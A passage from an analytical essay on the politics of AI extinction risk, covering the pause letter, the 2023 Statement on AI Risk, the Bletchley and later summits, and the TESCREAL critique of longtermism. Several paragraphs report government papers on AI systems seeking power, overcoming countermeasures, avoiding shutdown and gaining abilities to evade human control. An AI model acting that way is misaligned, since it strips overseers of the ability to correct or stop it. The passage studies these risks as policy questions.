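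Longtermism's influence on the letter is harder to show. The letter does not weigh future lives against present ones, and someone who cared only about people now alive could have agreed with all of it. Gebru and colleagues were judging the organisation behind it, the Future of Life Institute, which they described as aligned with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. The institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also deserve work, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. That record counts against the charge that the institute ignores present harms, though supporting a law takes little effort compared with making it a priority.

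The critics also pointed to money. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that suited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Musk launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, later in 2023, so the suspicion was reasonable in his case, but it does not explain why Bengio signed. Gebru later developed the ideological criticism at length with Torres in the paper that introduced the term TESCREAL.

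### Twenty-two words

That spring a reporter asked at a White House briefing whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, and the press secretary laughed. In *Facing ai extinction*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) recounts the exchange and answers that, unfortunately, it is not crazy. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, that colleagues feared for their careers if they raised it, and that he had initiated the statement that changed this.

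The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence that calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks" and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to its short preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of names would let them see how many others agreed.

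More than 350 people signed at first. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, and that it then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

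The statement does not explain how AI could kill everyone. Bova reported in Entrepreneur that Hendrycks listed several possibilities in an email to journalists, including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics and a dependence on AI that could make it hard to switch off. Hendrycks left these out of the statement because people who shared the general worry disagreed about the details. He left out policies for a similar reason, telling Roose that a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message".

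This tactic explains much of the difference between the two lists of names. The pause letter asked the laboratories to pause training more powerful models, and hardly any of their senior staff signed it. The statement asked nothing of them, so three chief executives could sign it and continue training larger models. It was very strong evidence that serious people feared extinction, but it gave almost no guidance on what to do, so governments could use it to support whatever policy they liked.

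### Why pandemics and nuclear war

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks explains why AI risk is compared to nuclear war and pandemics. He reasoned that countries could cooperate on AI as they had to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The public paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people equally unprepared.

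The headline of the release puts extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is more than the signatories agreed to. The word "alongside" in the statement they signed places three dangers on one list of priorities without ranking their size or probability. Someone who thought AI a hundred times less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe could still have signed. The comparison also makes the danger from AI seem somewhat more familiar. Readers know what pandemics and nuclear bombs do to people because both have already killed on a large scale, but anyone who claims that a chatbot could lead to everyone's death still has to argue how.

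The sentence does not mention climate change, and effective altruists discussed why under the announcement on their forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*. One commenter found the omission surprising, saying that climate change was the one global danger governments were handling fairly well. Others thought it sensible because the threats from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses involve fewer actors and, like an AI disaster, could arrive suddenly. They also suggested that a comparison with climate change could have drawn attacks from both parties in the United States. These explanations are readers' guesses, but the statement was meant to attract wide support, and its signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

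The same discussion records the most common complaint elsewhere online, that the companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Large firms can afford to comply with heavy rules that would ruin a newcomer. The complaint had some basis, since Altman had supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Defenders replied that most signatories were academics with nothing to sell. A critic answered that professors benefit too, because warning about distant extinction is easier than changing their own work that contributes to harm now. Motives probably varied a good deal among the 350 signatories, and the statement never mentioned licences.

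### Whether the statement is longtermist

The sentence does not refer to future generations. The death of eight billion people is reason enough to make preventing extinction a priority, so the signatories did not need to agree on whether future generations also matter morally.

The comparison even fits badly with strict longtermism. Pandemics and most imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors, so a longtermist who agreed with Parfit and Bostrom should rank extinction well above them, yet the statement lists it beside them. The statement also calls extinction from AI *a* global priority, whereas Bostrom had ranked existential risk first, second, third and fourth.

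The word "extinction" is the best evidence that the statement reflects concern for future generations. A group worried only about the living could just as well have warned of billions of deaths, and the difference between almost everyone dying and everyone dying matters most to someone who counts people not yet born. But "extinction" is also the strongest word available. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), Krueger went further than the statement, on the ground that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That argument doesn't depend on future people either, because its point is that the dead cannot benefit from good policy.

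The statement came partly from longtermist circles but does not make a longtermist argument, so refuting the moral case for future people would not refute it. It is weakest on the probability of extinction, where its only support is the authority of its signatories.

That authority had a quick effect. According to the blog post *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, written the same week, nobody laughed when a reporter next raised the question at the White House.

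### How the British government used the warning

Within five months, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the sentence word for word in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). A week later, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the speech, Sunak mentioned extinction only after weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. He presented it as the most unlikely and extreme case, and told people not to lose sleep over it.

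Sunak said he was acting anyway because "the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He also declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Warnings of human extinction had thus led to a testing institute and a scientific report, much less than the pause letter had asked for. Both would also be useful to people who were not concerned about extinction.

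*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, set the agenda in advance. It concentrated on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international bodies, to avoid duplicating work. This was a real reason, because those bodies were already working on such problems. But a meeting of political leaders attracts far more attention than an OECD working group, so the division of labour directed that attention to the less certain dangers.

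The summit papers were cautious. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper, covers two scenarios, one in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI and one in which AI systems seek power. Such systems would also need to be able to overcome countermeasures. The paper reports that many experts consider the likelihood very low and that some think the subject distracts from present harms. Its outside reviewers included Bengio, who had signed both letters, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about AI predictions.

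Officials did mention future generations in this paper, writing that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. This resembles Bostrom's definition of existential risk in form, but the threat is public mistrust. The remedy is to make AI trustworthy enough to use, so concern for future generations can evidently support building AI as well as slowing it down.

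*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the UK government's science office, concludes that there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, although many experts think one highly unlikely. AI systems would have to outpace efforts to contain them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off to pose such a threat. Failing to rule out a threat is a low standard, and it would justify research more easily than a ban. The annex also warns that many of the experts who expect human-level AI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Sunak had treated the developers' warnings as a reason to take the danger seriously, but this warning from his own officials is a reason to discount what developers say.

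### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In it, they recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, but do not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

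Some of the specialists' ideas survived. The governments mention "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also call fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content "critically important". A reader on the effective altruists' forum, commenting under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, gave the wording perhaps a B+ and noted that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or the death of every human.

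Governments could agree on the word "catastrophic" without deciding whether AI could kill everyone, because it covers an attack that kills thousands as well as one that kills billions. No country had to endorse a forecast. The declaration therefore shows wide agreement that advanced AI is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that the governments feared extinction. It created no binding duties, but its signatories resolved to cooperate on research and on policies that could differ by country, and to meet again. South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two summits, as SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported.

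### Two arguments over the word "existential"

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised it with two digital rights groups. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the largest American union federation were among the signatories. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote "existential risks" from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms they cited were workers fired by algorithms, borrowers assessed unfairly because of their postcodes, and people living under biometric surveillance.

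The protesters wanted to take part in the summit as much as they wanted a different agenda. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes the TUC's Kate Bell as saying that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. The government had planned for about 100 participants and said it had included some civil society groups, but the protesters complained in their letter that these groups' involvement was "selective and limited". They did not deny that AI might one day threaten everyone. They argued that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so their demand was partly about which problems to address first. This argument is plausible for rules on transparency and accountability, but weaker for dangers such as an AI-designed virus, which fair lending rules would not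 prevent.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, argued for a broader meaning of "existential" in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, during the summit (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris, 2023). She granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it is not also existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan, a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, or a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison. She added that widespread disinformation could be existential for democracy.

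Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the first three are not existential risks, because humanity's future survives them. The fourth could become one if democracy disappeared for good. Harris was using "existential" in its everyday sense, for a threat to someone's whole life. She also applied it to an attack that endangers "the lives of millions", which would leave most of humanity alive. She did not mention machines escaping human control. The speech is a good reminder that a risk can ruin a person's life without threatening everyone, but it makes the word less useful for distinguishing risks to individuals from risks to humanity.

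Harris defined AI safety as dealing with the "full spectrum" of risk and made announcements on several parts of it. The United States would set up its own AI Safety Institute, developers would have to report safety tests to the government, and ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. If the distraction claim were right, one would expect less money for such causes in the week when official interest in extinction was highest. One week cannot settle the question, since the foundations may have committed the money because of pressure from the critics. Researchers in Zurich later tested the claim by experiment.

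Her usage also appeared at the summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), the group on AI in society, chaired by the Dutch politician and Stanford researcher Marietje Schaake, concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy".

### Who paid the advisers

In the weeks before Bletchley, reporters began to ask how these ideas had entered government. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Critics told Politico that the fellows could steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now.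 Open Philanthropy and Horizon said the programme exists to bring technical expertise into government, and denied that it pushes fellows towards a particular policy.

Laurie Clarke had reported similar connections in Britain for the same outlet a month earlier. Sunak's AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, worked with outside groups that had ties to effective altruism, including the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

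These reports show that one donor helped pay for an unusually large share of the people advising on AI. They are weaker evidence that the donor determined what governments did. Such a network would have wanted the summit's scope to emphasise misuse and loss of control, as it did. It would have had less reason to want a declaration that does not mention extinction, or a discussion paper that gives the sceptics' view of loss of control. Governments that knew little about AI needed experts quickly, and effective altruists had spent a decade training some. An office can gain real expertise from a fellow and still hear too much from one side. Publicly disclosing who pays each adviser would help with this one-sidedness without losing the expertise.

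### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, twenty-five leading AI scientists complained that governments had done too little since Bletchley. The University of Oxford announced their paper, published in the journal *Science*, under the title *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Within a year the political setting had changed. Sunak lost office in July, and Donald Trump, who won the American election in November, revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to the White House.

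France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, without "safety" in the title, and President Macron used the occasion to promote investment. JD Vance, the new American vice president, told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the growing dangers. Civil society groups had also called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity, for nearly the opposite reason.

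Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Ministers now said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also kept working on loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute reported in December 2025 that some of the abilities AI models would need to evade human control were improving, though nobody knew whether the models would use them.

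The change of tone fits poorly with the simplest form of the distraction claim. If talk of extinction had been crowding out action on discrimination, that action should have become easier once leaders stopped talking about extinction. Instead, attention moved to economic growth and national security. In Britain the institute dropped bias from its priorities and kept the extreme risks, while in Washington the new administration was hostile to regulation of either kind. This probably happened because the new governments had different aims, so we can't infer much from the episode about what would have happened if Sunak and Biden had stayed in office and stopped talking about extinction.

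India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes, which also included economic growth, science and wider access to computing power. The expert report that Sunak had proposed, chaired by Bengio, continued after the politics behind it had changed, and its second edition appeared shortly before the summit.

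## The TESCREAL paper and the charge that longtermism is a dangerous ideology

Émile P. Torres defended longtermism in a book before becoming its best-known critic. Torres's October 2021 essay in the magazine Aeon, *Against longtermism*, describes the view as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres feared that people who took astronomical numbers of future lives seriously could excuse almost any harm to people now alive. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021, begins with Jaan Tallinn's remark that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres took the remark as a sign that longtermists could easily play down a disaster that leaves survivors.

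In April 2024 the journal First Monday published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a broader attack by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped write the "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies. According to a piece of the same title from DAIR, Gebru's research institute, the paper's central claim is that the values behind much of this effort have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru and Torres also conclude that the people racing to build AGI and those warning that it will kill everyone share one worldview.

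These works and several related critiques make claims about where longtermist ideas came from, who gains from them, what harms they could justify and who should decide humanity's future. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

### The seven ideologies

The companies that want to build AGI do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gebru and Torres object that nobody can properly test a system's safety without saying what the system is for. Engineers can check a translation program against its purpose, but they have no such standard for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead.

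This is one of the paper's best arguments, and it does not depend on any theory about ideology. Developers can answer part of it by testing for particular dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a virus. But a model that passes every test could still be dangerous in ways nobody thought to test for.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article written before the paper came out, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks profit is only part of the explanation. Torres thinks the rest is ideological, a vision of the future that came from seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL in roughly the order the movements appeared.

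| Movement | Central idea | People Torres connects with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | Technology should turn humans into superior "posthumans" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of modern transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress | Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Technology will soon change faster than people can comprehend | Ray Kurzweil |
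| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and upload their minds | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill |

Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow into each other until nobody can find the borders. Many people took part in several of the movements. Yudkowsky, who had been an Extropian alongside Bostrom, later founded LessWrong, the website around which rationalism grew. Goertzel, another former Extropian, gave "artificial general intelligence" its name.

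The movements also shared donors. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which Google later bought, and co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. The cryptocurrency millionaire Vitalik Buterin became the institute's main funder. According to Torres, most of these groups also share hopes for abundance, very long lives, and trillions of people or digital minds spread across the stars.

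Gebru and Torres link the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics through transhumanism. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and American states forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people on eugenic grounds. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Most modern transhumanists would leave such choices to individuals and parents, an approach philosophers call liberal eugenics. But Gebru and Torres argue that the older movement's prejudices about race, class and disability are still widespread among people trying to build AGI.

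### Where the ideas came from

The history is mostly sound for the early years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the Extropian movement, and investors from the same circles funded early work on both building AI and making it safe. The evidence is weaker for the leaders of today's companies. Torres points out that Musk shared one of Bostrom's founding papers with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", and called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Musk wrote both in 2022, seven years after helping to found OpenAI, so they are good evidence of what he believed by then but not of why the company exists.

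Torres's test for membership is also very loose. The Truthdig essay defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. Because longtermism grew out of effective altruism, almost every longtermist qualifies. So does someone who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets, even if that person finds space settlement absurd. Globaia fairly notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. But an ideology can hardly motivate people who have never heard of it, though it could still shape their work if their employers hold it.

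The charge of eugenics rests partly on Bostrom's own writing. His 2002 paper on existential risk raised the possibility that intellectually gifted people would have too few children to sustain an advanced civilisation. Torres quotes the passage as proof that eugenic thinking was in the field from the start. Bostrom added that measured IQ had been rising, and that human evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. He listed the risk in order to dismiss it, although his choice to include it is telling.

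Torres also uncovered a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom has repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. Another piece of evidence is a Vox report that leaders of effective altruism once tried out a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. These incidents are ugly, but they are few and cannot show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people now working on AGI.

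Even a fully accurate history linking longtermism to eugenics would not show that longtermists are wrong. Rejecting a belief because of its origin, without examining the belief itself, is the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. Whether a capable AI system would seek power depends on how engineers train it, not on who first worried about it. The history is a good reason to examine what longtermists mean by "intelligence" and by a "desirable" future, but it can't replace that examination.

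### One worldview or several

Torres argues that people who fear AGI and people who want to hurry it have more in common than they admit. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, on which effective altruism and accelerationism (the view that technology should advance as fast as possible) lie about an inch apart. AI ethics, which studies harms such as worker exploitation and biased algorithms, lies three feet from both. Anuja Jaiswal, a human rights consultant, reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) that Gebru and Torres treat utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin".

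The best reply comes from Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, who accepts part of the point. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. But Brennan observes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that both assume human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, because a medieval peasant would first notice that both American parties believe in elections and free speech.

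So the acronym can help an outsider follow a confusing argument. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* uses it this way, while sharing Gebru and Torres's disapproval. Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone who joins a conversation believes its premises. Many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI but reject transhumanism.

How much the shared premises matter depends on what one wants to know. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts by Andreessen, Gebru's institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Andreessen treats technology as a force that redeems humanity, while Yudkowsky's institute expects it to end in catastrophe. Gebru's institute sees technology as shaped by politics and local circumstances. Someone who doubts that AGI is possible has good reason to group the first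 two together. That grouping is of little use to a legislator deciding whether to restrict the training of new models, because Yudkowsky's institute would support the strictest law available and Andreessen would oppose any law.

People outside the TESCREAL bundle also came to fear extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for instance, did so after long careers in neural network research. Anyone who attributes their alarm to ideology has to explain how that ideology influenced them, because they could have changed their minds after looking at the systems they helped to invent.

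### Who gains

Other critics focus on money and power. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, attributes the movement's success to its fit with the economic system that brought us close to catastrophe. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

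Ball's claim is wrong as history, because writers from Samuel Butler to Bostrom described the danger long before OpenAI existed. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products or keep out competitors. He points out that several of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, while the median the year before was 5%.

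That refutes the claim that the fear is all marketing. But a company can benefit from a sincere belief, and critics can object to the effect without guessing at anyone's motives. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes this approach. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that longtermists worry about the one danger that costs AI companies nothing in the near term, since profits continue unless AI escapes control and kills everyone, at which point they no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid paying for the harm its products do today.

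This reasoning leaves out what governments could do if they believed the warnings. They could license large models, limit computing power or halt training, and each would cost the companies a great deal. Alexander notes that by the autumn of 2026 some company leaders were themselves proposing a coordinated slowdown. Still, Loi and colleagues are right about a milder version of the argument. A chief executive can sign a warning with no policy attached, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, without giving up much, whereas a duty to compensate people wrongly fired by an algorithm would cost the company money.

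Their evidence of political influence is thinner. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues see this as a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was already interested in AI before Katz arrived. Katz may have influenced Heinrich's views, but his appointment is poor evidence that he did.

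Critics have also exaggerated the movement's reach. Torres wrote in Aeon that it is "difficult to overstate how influential longtermism has become". An employee of Bostrom's institute replied in *Remarks about longtermism* that its influence is quite easy to overstate, since most people have never heard of longtermism and world leaders do not follow it. That was a fair answer in 2021, but the movement's influence is plainly greater five years later, after a series of summits and a large inflow of money into AI safety.

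Torres's critics Eli Sennesh and James Hughes think that TESCREAL is a conspiracy theory. They wrote for a transhumanist institute, so they were defending their own side, but their charge fits some of what Torres writes. A conspiracy theory typically presents scattered people and events as parts of one hidden plan, and treats disagreement among the plotters as unimportant. In *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026), Torres attributes the new prominence of AI safety to an apparent "coordinated effort" by "TESCREAL folks" to publicise a resignation from Anthropic. Organising publicity is a normal part of campaigning, and Brennan makes the same point about an earlier list of Torres's complaints, which includes raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists and seeking influence in governments.

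Torres has since begun doing some of these things. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres announces plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute, invites donations and looks forward to influencing young progressives who are entering Congress.

Calling the 2024 paper a conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres name people who wrote openly, attended the same conferences and disclosed their funding. Their argument does not depend on a secret plan, and it would be just as strong if everyone involved had acted sincerely. But they infer more agreement among these people than the real connections between them support.

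### What the numbers could excuse

The moral charge in *Against longtermism* does not depend on who funds whom. Torres has used an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In it, the head of the CIA tells the American president that someone in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, removing that chance saves ten billion lives in expectation. A president who trusted this arithmetic might then destroy all of Germany and its roughly 83 million people.

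Torres also quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. Beckstead reasoned that rich countries innovate more, so a life saved there could do more for the distant future, other things being equal. The argument bears on a practical decision, since charities choose between countries every day. But other things are not equal, because a donation saves far more lives in Africa, where effective altruists have spent heavily on fighting malaria.

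Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill reply that they accept limits on harming people. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* argues that Torres ignores how much longtermists differ from each other. Brennan adds that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases to test their principles. Longtermists who debate whether to kill four people for an infinitesimal cut in existential risk mostly regard the argument as a paradox they would like to solve.

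They even have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that they find it hard to say at what point one should refuse, or why at that point. But refusing is well justified, because people who become convinced that a massacre would save the world are far more likely to be mistaken than right. A massacre could also start a war that threatens everyone, and even a strict longtermist should count that risk against it.

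This reply reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Many people who believe in rights think a large enough disaster can override them, so that it may be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in risk is worth millions of lives, so the exception would apply almost all the time. Limits on harming people are reliable only if longtermists also refuse to treat a tiny chance of a vast benefit as equivalent to averting a disaster. Some do refuse, but they give up part of the reasoning that made the future seem overwhelmingly important.

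Torres's most troubling piece of evidence is a remark Yudkowsky made about actual policy. Yudkowsky had proposed an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to form a viable population with a food supply. In that case, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

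A rough calculation shows how much that answer depends on counting future people. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and a nuclear war would prevent this but kill 99.99% of the population. Of the 8.1 billion people alive today, the expected deaths from AI are about 7.3 billion, while the war would kill all but about 800,000 people. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore prefer the risk from AI, but someone who also counts all the survivors' descendants should prefer the war.

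Brennan defends the air strikes, but not this arithmetic. Nuclear powers have weighed the risk of war against other dangers since 1945, and NATO did so again when it armed Ukraine. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and if a state ignored it, the others would face the same unpleasant choice. This is a good defence of enforcing a treaty, but it doesn't justify treating the loss of almost all of humanity as acceptable.

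Torres gives few examples of longtermists actually doing harm. The worst is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who built a cryptocurrency business to earn money for good causes and defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. Brennan replies that the movement universally condemned him and that every large movement contains people who do evil. The movement did condemn him, but only after the fraud, and this doesn't settle whether a habit of weighing all harms against enormous benefits made the fraud easier to justify. These replies refute the claim that the movement already does what Torres fears, but not the warning about what the theory permits.

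Much of this apparently moral dispute is about facts. Torres worries that longtermists neglect the climate. Brennan answers that Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand, and that anyone who gives future people the same moral weight as people alive today should find even this alarming enough to consider grounding aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because Ord and others think it is about a hundred times more dangerous. If they came to share Torres's view of AI, they would work on the climate, in keeping with their own philosophy.

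### Loi and colleagues against the arithmetic

AlgorithmWatch objects to the longtermist calculation itself. Loi and colleagues argue that once the calculation includes extinction, any chance of it, however speculative, outweighs every present concern. Rights and dignity are left out, in their view, because nobody can express them as a number that competes with trillions of lives. They conclude that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method.

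This is true of a strong longtermist who applies expected value without limit, but less true of the people who give away the money. Brennan compares them to fruit pickers, who do best by taking the easy apples from many trees instead of stripping one tree bare. Open Philanthropy accordingly funded both global health and AI safety. Brennan also remarks that nobody has rebuilt their life around a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will arrive within two centuries. Most people who fear AI expect it soon and think it quite likely to go badly, so they aren't relying on tiny probabilities.

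Loi and colleagues have a stronger point about which dangers longtermists include in their calculations. They argue that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could leave governments unable to cooperate and the world unable to handle an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, though they admit that they have no measurements of such a bias. MacAskill, whom they cite, lists AI-enabled autocracy among the great challenges ahead, so some longtermists have noticed such political risks. Still, the argument gives longtermists a reason to care about present harms without changing their moral theory, and it is more likely to persuade them than the complaint that numbers leave out dignity.

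AlgorithmWatch also says it takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter. It objects to the "moral mathematics" and offers a practical alternative: tools for checking how a system affects fundamental rights, investigations of data centres and of the workers who train AI, and tests of how chatbots handle elections. Most people who fear extinction could support all of this.

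### Who decides

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most careful of these critiques more than two years before the TESCREAL paper. Both worked at the centre of the field, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at its counterpart in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they welcome the study of human extinction but object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the field.

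The approach combines three views. Transhumanism offers the hope of better, posthuman lives. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, makes it good to create as many of those lives as possible. Strong longtermism makes doing so an overriding duty. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that few authors match in every detail, just as people speak of capitalism although no two capitalist countries are the same. Their target is clearer than Torres's because they describe a set of beliefs rather than a set of people.

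Cremer and Kemp show how the beliefs have entered the definitions of existential risk. Bostrom's 2013 typology counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. If people lived on Earth for another billion years, peacefully and fairly but without any great technical advance, the typology would put that future in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. They suspect that most people would find the comparison bizarre.

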